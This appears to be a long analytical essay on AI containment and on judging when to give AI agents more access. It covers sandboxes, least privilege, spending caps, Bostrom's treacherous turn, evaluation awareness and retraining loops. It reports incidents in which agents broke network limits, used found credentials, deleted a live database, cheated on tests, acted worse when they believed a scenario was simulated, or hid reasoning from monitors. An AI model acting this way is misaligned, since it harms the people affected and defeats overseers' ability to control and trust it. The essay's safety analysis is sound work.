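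The toolkit's guidance divides isolation into three decisions for testers: which tools the model may use, how strongly to protect the computer that hosts the sandbox, and which other systems the agent can reach over the network. Strength in one part doesn't make up for weakness in another. The agents in AISI's July tests could reach strangers without breaking out of their sandbox because they had an open internet connection.

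Outside controls can also contain mistakes. Babcock and colleagues recommended several overlapping layers, so that one flaw would not let a system escape. Anthropic admitted after its incidents that it had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment. It then searched its recent internal tests for similar problems. In those that used its own sandbox software, it found no model that had broken through the sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find configuration mistakes that models had made use of, but none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

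### Least privilege and blocking by default

Least privilege means giving a system only the access its current task needs. *SkillScope* (2026) traces the principle to the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, and notes that the same action may be necessary for one task and excessive for another. A developer therefore can't rely on labelling each tool safe or dangerous once for all tasks.

Companies have rarely applied the principle this strictly to people. They give employees access by role, because nobody could change every employee's permissions for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains that an agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the agent's permissions when someone assigns the task. The paper argues that nobody can misuse a credential that was never issued, so the protection should hold however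 capable agents become.

There is a strong argument for withholding a credential from an agent, but the agent may find a different one, as Mythos 5 did before it entered the security company's database. Withholding credentials works best when the network is also restricted and the sandbox contains no spare credentials.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege at five levels. Suppose a company asks an agent to email this month's invoices.

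1. **Tools:** the agent can see the billing and email tools, but not the payroll tool.
2. **Steps:** it can send email only once the invoices are ready.
3. **Details of each action:** it can send only this month's invoices, and only to the customers they concern.
4. **Data:** the billing tool gives it names and amounts, but hides bank details.
5. **Delegation:** if it asks a second agent to check the layout, that agent can't send email.

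Software that sets these permissions has to interpret the task, and the wording may be ambiguous. Someone might also manipulate the instructions so that they seem to require more access. If a language model interprets the task, the limit again depends partly on a model's judgement.

Blocking by default applies least privilege to a network. The developer lists the connections an agent may make, and the network blocks all others. If the list leaves out something necessary, the task fails and somebody can add it. An incomplete list of prohibitions is more dangerous, because the agent can do anything the author forgot to prohibit, such as submitting a false witness statement through a police form.

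The University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI* recommends starting with a network profile that allows common development services and blocks everything else. Each project can add the addresses it needs in a file stored with its code. When someone signs in to Claude from inside a sandbox, the login token stays outside the sandbox, where the agent can't take it.

Permitting an agent to reach an address can still give it too much access. Programmers use the same websites to download tools, publish code and write to each other, so an agent that only needs to download might also be able to contact strangers. Finer controls could allow downloads but block the agent from posting.

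### How much an unnoticed failure can cost

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much money an agent could waste before anyone stops it:

exposure = spending rate × number of copies × time until stopped

At an illustrative $200 an hour, one agent could spend $14,400 in three days, or about $33 in ten minutes. Each additional copy could spend the same amount.

| Copies | Stopped after ten minutes | Stopped after three days |
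|---|---|---|
| 1 | $33 | $14,400 |
| 10 | $333 | $144,000 |
| 1,200 | $40,000 | $17.28 million |

Agents keep running until somebody stops them, which may be long after the first alarm. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board and decided there was no need to stop the test. The period that OpenAI later defined as the Hugging Face incident began on 7 July, ten days after the alert.

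A spending cap limits the loss even if nobody notices the problem. With a cap on each agent, the formula becomes

exposure = number of copies × the smaller of (cap) and (spending rate × time until stopped)

An agent that spends $200 an hour reaches a $100 spending cap after half an hour. If nobody notices for three days, the cap reduces the loss from $14,400 to $100. If a monitor stops the agent after ten minutes, the loss is about $33 and the cap makes no difference.

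Developers can therefore make up for slow monitoring with tighter caps, or allow more spending if they can detect and stop misuse quickly. Suppose a company runs ten agents and is willing to lose $1,000. If each agent can spend $200 an hour, the company must be able to stop them all within half an hour, whereas a cap of $20 an hour each gives it five hours.

A spending cap limits losses even from misbehaviour nobody foresaw, which makes it particularly useful for an unfamiliar system. But it also stops legitimate work that is expensive. With good monitoring, developers can tell such work from misbehaviour, so they can allow larger budgets without accepting equally large losses.

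### Harms that a budget doesn't measure

In April 2026 a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and a single request, which also removed the backups stored alongside the data. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Even at $200 an hour, nine seconds of the agent's time would cost only 50 cents, so a spending limit would be unlikely to prevent a deletion like this.

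TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the company's founder blamed the surrounding systems more than the model's decision. The agent had access to a credential with broad permissions, and the cloud provider carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. A spending cap low enough to prevent the deletion would leave an agent unable to do anything useful, and a person reviewing an alarm would have been too slow to stop it. A narrower credential or a confirmation step might have prevented the loss, and separate backups would have made it much easier to repair.

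For harms like these, developers can replace the spending rate in the formula with a more relevant rate. An agent that sends 20 deceptive messages an hour will send 1,440 in three days, and a cap of ten messages would limit the damage more directly than a cap on money. If a single action could do irreversible damage, such as deleting the only copy of a database or publishing private records, the sensible cap is zero unless a person approves the action.

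A budget also limits only the developer's own spending. Omohundro expected powerful systems to seek more resources, and an agent that obtains computing power from someone else doesn't add to its developer's bill. Developers need limits on network access and credentials to prevent an agent from doing this.

### What changed in 2026

Both AISI and Anthropic tightened their limits after the summer's incidents. AISI had given agents open internet access by default in its hacking tests, where they were supposed to break into computers, although it used fine-grained network controls in all its other tests. Staff must now justify internet access each time, and the institute is building finer network controls into its hacking tests.

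Anthropic now expects cybersecurity tests of its models, including those run by outside organisations, to run without internet access by default. The only permitted connection is to the service that runs the model, and the keys for that service must stay outside the sandbox. Testers should check the configuration before every evaluation and confirm that the model can complete the task by legitimate means.

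They should also have the model look for weaknesses in its own sandbox before the real tests begin. People closely supervise this search, which runs without an internet connection and ideally inside a second sandbox. The model has instructions to stop and report if it gets out. The second sandbox is there because, as Babcock and colleagues observed, checking whether a system is safe to test may itself be unsafe.

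Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to model parameters or customer data. Standing access is permission that remains in place even when nobody is using it, so anyone who takes over the account can use it immediately. Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and required internal services to verify each other's identity.

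Most of this company-wide work began in April, before the incidents came to light, but it did not prevent them. Anthropic says the effort overlooked tests, especially those run by outside organisations. A limit protects only the places where somebody has applied it, and a company can secure its own network well while a contractor leaves a connection open. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent incidents like the attack on Hugging Face as agents become more capable.

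### What the limits cost

Babcock and colleagues sorted containment methods by how much they burden developers and limit the system. Light methods, such as an accessible off switch, take about as much effort as adopting a new software library. Medium ones noticeably reduce a system's performance or make it harder to develop. Heavy ones severely reduce its usefulness, for instance by allowing it only to answer multiple-choice questions. In 2016 they thought researchers did not need, and would not adopt, anything beyond light methods for the systems of the time.

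Anthropic's work in 2026 required far more than that. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Companies under more commercial pressure may be unwilling to do the same, particularly if their competitors don't.

Limits also make some tests less informative. AISI had allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it, and an agent without it might seem less dangerous than it is. Time limits have a similar effect, since an agent that needs 40 minutes to complete a task will fail if the tester stops it after 15. To find out the most a system can do, testers have to relax some limits, which makes the test more dangerous.

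A restricted environment may also reveal to the agent that it is being tested. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment in which researchers placed a coding agent in a sandbox with tight network restrictions and asked it to find out where it was. The agent identified AISI, worked out an employee's full name and pieced together a timeline of the institute's research. The researchers strengthened the sandbox after each round, but the agent kept finding other ways to recover the same information. Removing every clue may not help, because an unusually empty environment can also suggest a test. A simulated internet would look less empty, but it might reinforce a model's tendency to assume its surroundings aren't real.

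People who work with the limits every day have a strong reason to ask for exceptions. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and the controls wrongly refuse 5% of them, somebody has to deal with ten interruptions a day, and the easiest solution is to give the agent broader access. Babcock and colleagues warned that even when a system is disconnected from the internet, developers might create new connections to get around technical problems.

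*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring the wrongful refusals, delays and burden on users that a control causes, as well as the attacks it prevents. Fewer wrongful refusals would reduce the pressure for exceptions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes making consequential increases in access harder to obtain than minor ones. It notes that people who approve requests rarely consider how much access the agent already has or how often it has asked.

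Some exceptions will still be reasonable, but they can outlast the reasons for them, as AISI's decision about internet access did. If that exception had expired with each new model, someone would at least have had to decide again.

### How much access business agents have

In guidance published with international partners, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told organisations to limit agents to low-risk tasks and strictly control their access. Surveys suggest that many businesses do not follow this advice, though companies that sell security products paid for most of these surveys.

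In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals. Its *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 74% said agents often receive more access than necessary. Just over half said that agents at least sometimes inherit access intended for people or other systems, and only 18% based an agent's access on the agent's own permissions. Aembit, which sells software for managing agents' access, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

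Another survey, commissioned by the security company Cequence, found that many of the 202 IT and security leaders questioned were more confident than their practices justified. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that 94% were confident their agents did not have excessive access, but only 33% enforced least privilege, so at least 61% were confident without enforcing it. TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds* reports that the organisations not enforcing least privilege relied on broad standing permissions, and that 65% of all the organisations said an agent had acted outside its intended scope.

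Enforcing least privilege may reduce such incidents, but the evidence is weak. Digitalisation World's *AI holds more privileged access than human counterparts* describes research by the access-management company Teleport, in which 76% of organisations with over-privileged AI systems reported incidents, compared with 17% of those that enforced least privilege. Organisations that restrict access carefully probably take other precautions too, so least privilege can't be credited with the whole difference.

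Permission records avoid some of the problems with surveys. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* examined the accounts of 2.4 million people and found that they used only 4% of their permissions over 90 days. Oso sells access controls, and some of the unused permissions may have been for work that people do once a year. Even so, an agent that inherits an employee's account will usually receive far more access than the employee uses. Nobody removes the excess because most employees never try it and it causes little trouble, but an agent whose first approach has failed is much more likely to try it.

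## Whether good behaviour under limits carries over to greater power

When developers relax a limit, they assume that a system that behaved well with little access will also behave well with more. The proposal depends on this assumption because nobody can observe how a system uses power it doesn't have yet.

Employers make the same inference when they promote people. Suppose a bookkeeper has handled a company's petty cash honestly for a year, and the owner now gives him control of the main account. He may face new temptations, such as a kickback from a supplier. Careless arithmetic that used to cost the company a few pounds a month may now cost it thousands. Or he may have been honest only because the owner counted the cash every evening.

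The inference can fail in the same ways for an AI system. New situations may bring out tendencies that nobody has tested. Without an open internet connection, for example, AISI's hacking tests would have revealed little about how Mythos 5 treats strangers.

Greater ability may also make an existing tendency dangerous. During training, about one in five of Mythos Preview's attempts to get past its network limits succeeded. A more skilful successor that made the same number of attempts could succeed up to five times as often, and each success might do more damage. Counting only the attempts would not reveal this change.

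A system may behave well because it knows people are watching. Its good record is then weak evidence of what it will do when they watch less closely or can no longer stop it.

Developers use this inference when judging new models as well as when granting permissions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, undiscovered misalignment is unlikely in newer models, partly based on experience with earlier ones. One limitation it lists is that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

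The inference is safer in the other direction, from a more capable model to a less capable one. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 noted that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk. But according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic then raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from very low to low because the summer's incidents had made it less certain. When developers apply a conclusion about one model to another, they also carry over any mistake in the original assessment.

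### The treacherous turn

In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom made the best-known argument against inferring that an AI that behaves well under limits will also behave well with greater power. He described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own goals once it is too strong to stop.

1. An intelligent system can have almost any final goal, so a capable system may want something its makers don't.
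2. Whatever its goal, the system is more likely to achieve it if it survives and has plenty of resources.
3. While the system is weak, people can shut it down or change it, and they are more likely to do so if it misbehaves.
4. A weak system that understands this will cooperate, whether its goal is good or bad.
5. Its cooperation is therefore poor evidence that its goal is good.
6. Once the system is strong enough, it can get what it wants without cooperating.
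7. A system with a bad goal will then stop cooperating, perhaps without warning.

*Treacherous Turn*, a reference entry, gives two reasons for the sixth step. A strong system can take by force what it previously had to trade for, and it can resist people who try to shut it down or change its goals. It might gain one of these abilities well before the other.

A clean test record may reveal little about whether a system is only pretending to behave well. Suppose developers think there is an 80% chance that a new system is sound and never misbehaves, a 15% chance that it is careless and misbehaves in 5% of tests, and a 5% chance that it is a pretender that behaves perfectly in every test. After 100 clean tests, the chance that it is careless falls to 0.1%, but the chance that it is a pretender rises to 5.9%. However many clean tests follow, the chance that it is sound can't exceed 80/85, or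 94.1%.

Danaher objected that, on this view, no amount of evidence could rule out a treacherous turn, and that people might already have built a dangerous AI without knowing it. The calculation supports him only if a pretending system never misbehaves in tests. If it misbehaved in just 1% of them, 100 clean tests would reduce the chance that the system was pretending to about 2%, and 1,000 would reduce it almost to zero.

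The argument also depends on the model having a goal that lasts from testing into use. If current models have only changing tendencies, as some evidence about their goals suggests, they have no plan that would give them a reason to wait. A model also normally starts each task without memory of the last one, so each copy would have to decide independently to wait. They might all do so if training had given them the same goal, but that is a further assumption.

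A turn can happen without deception. Bostrom imagined an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being useful and making money. Later it becomes able to implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, which achieves the same goal more reliably. Its earlier good behaviour depended on its being unable to do this.

Bostrom also expected progress to mislead people. He argued that as long as most accidents come from incompetence, such as self-driving cars that crash, smarter systems really will be safer, and people who warn of danger will keep being wrong. Recent models show hints of this pattern. Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 less well aligned than its more capable Opus and Mythos models, although Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Opus 5. Better behaviour in more capable models fits Bostrom's argument, but it also fits the simpler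 explanation that they have better learned what their developers tried to teach them.

### Whether a young system can hide

Bieger and colleagues replied in 2015 that a baby-level AI couldn't charm its keepers or hide its intelligence, and that even under the most extreme predictions, a harmless system would not become a threat to humanity in a single step. Developers would therefore have a chance to intervene.

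They also questioned whether betrayal would be worth the risk to the AI. An intelligent system knows that it makes mistakes, and a failed bid for power could lead to its destruction. Even gathering information about how to seize power might alert people, and the AI couldn't rule out that a stronger AI was waiting for it to try. These are good reasons for a weak system to cooperate, which Bostrom expects it to do anyway, but they are less reassuring about a system that has a good chance of succeeding.

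The claim about hiding doesn't hold for today's models, which are already highly capable when developers first use them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that before its release the model solved two open problems in black hole physics. The model also took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

Some new models are also good at concealment. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling the contents of its chain of thought and at completing side tasks without detection. Its testers had told it to do the side tasks, so the results show that the model can deceive but not whether it would choose to.

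There is little sign so far that AI systems behave well under limits only to act differently once they have more power. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 inside the company found no long-term strategic deception. Staff also looked for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities. They had a model grade 800 randomly chosen transcripts, and it rated none of them above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. At 95% confidence, up to about 0.4% of such transcripts could still contain it, and the true figure could be higher if the grading model missed some cases.

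Bieger and colleagues may still be right about a transitional stage, because a system that has only just become able to deceive will probably do it badly. The model that Treutlein and colleagues trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example, wrote down its reasons for behaving well where anyone could read them. Developers can catch such clumsy deception only if they are monitoring the system at the time, which in a modern model may be partway through training.

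Their claim about single steps has held up better. Neither Mythos 5 nor Mythos 5.2 was a leap from harmless to catastrophic. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged the improvement roughly on trend. In November, METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above" Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results.

But a chance to intervene is useful only if somebody can assess the increase in power in time. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 came out about ten weeks apart. METR's tasks were also too easy to establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities, so METR based its judgement partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

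### How often models notice a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters to both sides of this argument because a system can't adjust its behaviour to a test it doesn't notice. Researchers usually measure it by searching the model's chain of thought for remarks about being tested.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI figures showing that a model's unprompted remarks can be a misleading measure of whether it recognises tests. When AISI asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But the rate at which the models mentioned being tested without prompting fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. A developer who counted only those remarks would have thought that awareness had fallen by almost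 four-fifths. Asking can also mislead, because the question may prompt a model to work out something it hadn't considered during the task.

Anthropic also checks a model's internal activity for awareness of being tested. An investigating model reads each audit transcript with the help of interpretability tools, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects awareness of a test to a particular choice the audited model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached this level for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

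An earlier figure for Mythos Preview counts all transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test, whether or not this affected its choices. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, puts the figure at about 29% of transcripts.

To see how much awareness could distort a test, suppose a model notices some of its tests at random and always behaves well in those. Then

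rate when unaware = measured rate / (1 − share of tests noticed)

If the model notices 43% of its tests, it misbehaves when unaware about 1.75 times as often as the tests indicate. This factor rises to 10 if it notices 90%, and to 100 if it notices 99%. The distortion may already be worse than the formula suggests, because models don't notice tests at random. The clearest remarks from Mythos Preview came mainly in the most extreme scenarios and in ones that openly suggested a test. If a model notices every test for one serious kind of misconduct, those tests may reveal nothing about it.

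*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that larger models are more aware of being tested. In all six models the paper examined, a simple program could use the model's internal activity to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones fairly well. This shows that the models represent some difference between the two kinds of prompt, but not that they think they are being tested.

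### Checking the tools that look for awareness

Researchers can't easily check such internal readings, because they don't know when a model has really recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to solve this by training Qwen3.5-27B to signal when it believes it is being tested. They trained it on 164,470 invented documents about a family of AI models that add the symbol § to their answers when they hold that belief. They then trained Qwen to stop mentioning tests or the symbol in its chain of thought.

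The trained model used the symbol in 99.7% of its answers to a standard multiple-choice exam, but in only 5.0% of its answers to a set of harmful requests. The latter rose to 94.3% when its instructions said it was being evaluated. When they said it wasn't, the model used the symbol in under 1% of its answers to every set of questions. Its use of the symbol therefore depended on the information it had about whether it was being evaluated, though without such instructions it depended mostly on whether a question looked like an exam.

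The researchers then used three kinds of interpretability tool to predict the symbol from the model's internal activity. They measured how often a tool ranked a randomly chosen answer with the symbol above one without it. Guessing would score 50%. The best versions of the three kinds had median scores of 66%, 72% and 63% across four sets of questions. These scores are probably too high, because the researchers picked the best of many versions after seeing the results.

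The study used one model and didn't include the tool that Anthropic uses to turn internal activity into readable descriptions, so it doesn't refute the 43% figure. But it shows that a tool can seem to measure awareness and still be unreliable about individual answers.

### What models do when they notice

Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being evaluated, according to Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*. Anthropic later suppressed the internal activity associated with evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that the model then misbehaved more, especially by cooperating with people who wanted to misuse it. Altering a model's internal activity can have side effects, but the increase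 in misbehaviour is still worrying.

In other experiments, cited by Donnelly and colleagues, Knecht and colleagues added remarks about being tested to the reasoning of several publicly available models, or removed such remarks. This had at most a small effect on the models' answers.

Telling a model that it is being tested can affect successive models very differently. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick test on one task that offered a tempting way to cheat. Adding a line to tell the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result tentative.

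Across a larger set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, and it seemed to lie and overstate its results about as much as Opus 5.5. Its lower cheating rate may therefore reflect its behaviour in tests that are easy to recognise more than its behaviour elsewhere.

A model can also behave worse when it thinks it is being tested. Google DeepMind researchers found that recognising an artificial scenario didn't reliably improve Gemini's conduct. The effect, they wrote, "depends on what the model thinks the environment is for". Gemini did more unethical things when it took a scenario for a puzzle or a hacking challenge. In Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, Mythos 5 similarly behaved worse because it was confident it was in a simulation, although its targets were real.

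Anthropic saw both kinds of response in Mythos 5.1. In one simulation, the model talked for many months with a user who had come to depend on it. It refused to make major decisions for the user and kept recommending friends and a therapist. Its internal activity suggested it regarded the whole conversation as a graded exercise. In other cases, the model seemed to think it was in a fake environment meant to test whether it would refuse a request, and it complied anyway.

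A test that a model recognises can therefore make it look safer or more dangerous than it is. Anthropic wants Claude to behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, in which case awareness would not distort the results. But cheema complains that the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody outside the company can correct its audit scores for the effect.

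### Making the inference safer

Developers can increase a system's access in small steps, perhaps by permitting one more website or a slightly larger budget. Each step exposes the system to few new situations and gives any harmful tendency only a little more power. Small steps don't help against a system that is waiting to misbehave until nobody can stop it, since it has good reason to behave well at each one. They can also add up unnoticed. Twenty increases of 10%, for example, multiply a budget by 6.7. Developers also can't increase ability as gradually as access, because a new model may gain many abilities at once.

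Making tests more realistic is the most direct way to deal with a system that behaves differently when it notices it is being watched. OpenAI has shown that this is possible for ordinary chats by replaying conversations, which a model could barely tell from real use. Realistic tests may become harder to make as models grow. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) found that larger models recognise tests less by how a question is laid out and more by the situation it describes, so removing exam-like wording will help less.

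In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) proposes keeping information about particular tests and oversight methods out of the text used to train potentially dangerous models. This seems sensible, though the case for it still relies mostly on intuition and conceptual arguments.

Realistic tests also help with new situations that developers can think of. But they can't reproduce the situation that matters most in Bostrom's argument, where nobody can stop the system. To find out what it would do then, developers would have to either trick it into believing that nobody could stop it or actually give up control.

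Evidence from inside a model might reveal a bad motive before the model acts on it, which makes it the best hope against a system that only pretends to be good. Bostrom thought a clever system might hide its thoughts if it expected people to read them. Hiding them could be very difficult, since the system would still need them to plan. For now, the bigger problem is that the tools for reading a model's thoughts are unreliable. Even a perfect tool might not reveal a tendency that appears only in a situation the model has never met, or show that a harmless habit will become dangerous with greater ability.

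Developers can also repeat the whole assessment whenever a system becomes more capable. This is the best protection against old tendencies that become dangerous, because the new assessment can measure what the system is now able to do with them. It can also include situations that only a more capable system would encounter. But if a model behaves well only in tests it recognises, repeating those tests will falsely reassure developers again. Given the rise from 32% to 43%, later assessments may also be less trustworthy than earlier ones.

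Repeated assessments also need a point at which the conclusion would change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes how each model scores a little higher than the last and Anthropic decides whether it has crossed a threshold. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the participants' work without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agreed that 15 days did not cross the threshold, but he wanted to know what number would.

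Reassessment matters more if METR is right that current models pose low risk mainly because their abilities are limited. Each gain in ability would then weaken the case that the models are safe, even if their behaviour stayed the same.

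## What evidence would justify giving a system more

Bieger and colleagues advised developers to go only as far as they felt comfortable, but didn't explain how to judge that. For a usable rule, developers have to state how large a chance of a serious flaw they will accept before they grant a particular permission. They should accept a smaller chance when the possible harm is greater or harder to undo.

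### Setting the bar for each permission

Suppose that granting a permission now, instead of after more testing, brings a benefit B, and that a flawed system would use the permission to do harm H. If p is the chance that the system has such a flaw, granting the permission makes sense when

p × H < B, or p < B / H

If the benefit is $1,000 and the harm could reach $20,000, developers can accept a 5% chance of a flaw. If the harm could reach $1 million, they can accept only a 0.1% chance.

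Harm that nobody can undo makes H larger and takes away the chance to learn from a mistake. A developer who lets an agent edit backed-up files and watches what happens may discover a flaw and only have to restore the files. That experiment isn't safe if the agent is editing the only copy.

Developers can justify a permission by gathering more evidence or by making the harm it could cause repairable. If a separate backup cuts the possible loss from $1 million to $20,000, the acceptable chance of a flaw rises fiftyfold. A backup usually costs much less than gathering evidence that is fifty times stronger.

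The rule cannot be applied where nobody can put a credible price on the harm, as with deaths or a permanent loss of control. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, the reliability researchers Littlewood and Strigini (2011) discuss systems whose safety nobody can demonstrate before use. Society could hold such a system to a laxer standard early in its life, but they want that choice made openly, as a political decision about acceptable risk, rather than justified by overstating the technical evidence.

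### What a passed test is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a test result should change the estimate of p. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new system has a serious flaw. A test catches the flaw 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm, so a flawed system passes 20% of the time and a sound one always passes. After one pass,

chance of a flaw = (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) = 2.2%

If the system then passes two more tests that are just as good and independent of the first, the 0.2 becomes 0.2³, or 0.008, and the chance of a flaw falls to about 0.09%. The table combines these results with the decision rule, using invented figures for harm and a benefit of $1,000 in every row.

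| New permission | Possible harm | Acceptable chance of a flaw | Independent passes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read public websites | $5,000 | 20% | 0 |
| Edit files that have a backup | $20,000 | 5% | 1 |
| Email customers | $200,000 | 0.5% | 2 |
| Delete records that have no backup | $1 million | 0.1% | 3 |

This calculation depends on the tests being independent. If all three have the same blind spot, a flawed system that passes one will pass them all, and the chance of a flaw stays at 2.2% however many such tests the developers add. Three Petri audits with different seeds but the same judge may come close to this, as may any set of tests that the model can recognise as tests.

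Most real tests fall in between. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe a similar problem with backup programs. Engineers sometimes have separate teams write several versions of a program, hoping that the versions will fail on different inputs. In experiments this improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. Some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail, even when the teams share nothing.

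Flaws also vary in how hard they are to find. Suppose each test catches the easier half of serious flaws 99% of the time and the harder half 61% of the time. The average is still 80%. But after a system passes three tests, the chance that it has a serious flaw is about 0.33%, nearly four times the figure for fully independent tests, because the flaws that the first test misses are mostly the hard ones. By the table's standard, the system could email customers but not delete records.

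Developers also need to justify the initial 10% estimate. A developer who starts from 50% would estimate a 17% chance of a flaw after one pass, so two developers can run the same tests and disagree.

### Why training until the model passes weakens the test

When a model fails a test, developers normally retrain it and test it again. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a strategy essay from 2025, bases a plan on this loop. In this plan, developers fine-tune a model, audit it at several points by many methods, and look for the cause of any warning sign. They rewind the training as far as necessary, change it and try again. They keep monitoring the model after release, and if they find a serious warning sign, they go back to looking for the cause.

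The essay conjectures that this process will usually end after a fairly small number of rounds, and that a model which then sets off no alarms is very likely to be sound. It also explains that the second conjecture can fail because each round selects slightly for models that evade the tests. After many rounds, the developers may have found a model that evades the tests instead of one that behaves well.

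Suppose a flawed model fails a test, and each round of retraining has a 50% chance of removing the flaw, a 10% chance of hiding it from the test, and a 40% chance of changing nothing. The developers retrain the model until it passes. The flaw is then five times as likely to have been removed as hidden, so there is about a 17% chance that the model still has it. A model that passes the same test on its first attempt has only a 2.2% chance of being flawed.

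Training a new model from scratch would avoid this, because the new model has not been adjusted in response to the test. But a long run of failures suggests that the training method is bad. If nine in ten of the models it produces are flawed, a model that passes the test still has a 64% chance of being flawed.

How quickly the tests stop being reliable depends on how many there are and how much they differ. By the essay's own guess, a developer with excellent versions of all its proposed methods might repeat the loop thousands of times without much damage, while one with only two or three could be misled after a handful of rounds. The essay recommends adding new tests late in the process if the loop has run many times. Developers can also hold back one good test that never influences training and use it only for the final decision.

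Repairing a faulty training task instead of training against the symptom also reduces the risk. In the calculation, if the repair were as likely as training against the symptom to remove the flaw, but hid it only 1% of the time, the chance of a hidden flaw would be 2% instead of 17%.

The essay reported in 2025 that there were almost no clear cases of naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing before release could not have caught. The incidents of 2026 arguably fit that claim. Anthropic's later simulations readily brought out the same kind of behaviour in Mythos 5, so a test could have found the problem, but nobody had run it in time. The plan also assumes systems at about the level of human experts, and the essay predicts that it will start to fail with models that reason about AI safety much better than people do.

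### What a clean record can establish

A system that has worked for months without trouble seems to have earned some trust. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much in 1993. They imagined an observer who knows nothing in advance about a program's failure rate and has watched it run for a time t₀ without failing. If conditions stay the same,

chance of no failure for a further time t = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

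When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. After 30 clean days, a system has an even chance of another 30, and only about an 8% chance of a clean year.

An observer with other grounds for confidence can expect a longer time to failure than testing alone would support, but that expectation rests mostly on those other grounds. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who needs a typical time to failure of a million hours, and can test for only a thousand, must more or less believe in the million-hour figure before testing begins.

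A developer's success with earlier products is limited evidence that a new one will succeed. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the eleventh product still has a one in twelve chance of failing. This estimate also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and engineers have no accepted way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

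Testing cannot practically show that a system meets very strict reliability requirements. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a flight system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure would be about ten billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

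AI developers have an advantage here because they can run many copies at once. With a million copies, the wait would fall to just over a year. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap computing had already made very long simulated tests feasible, but that other doubts then limited how much confidence the results could give, such as whether the program that decides what counts as a failure is correct. For AI systems, that program is often another model, and Claude models acting as judges have given wrong verdicts on other Claude models.

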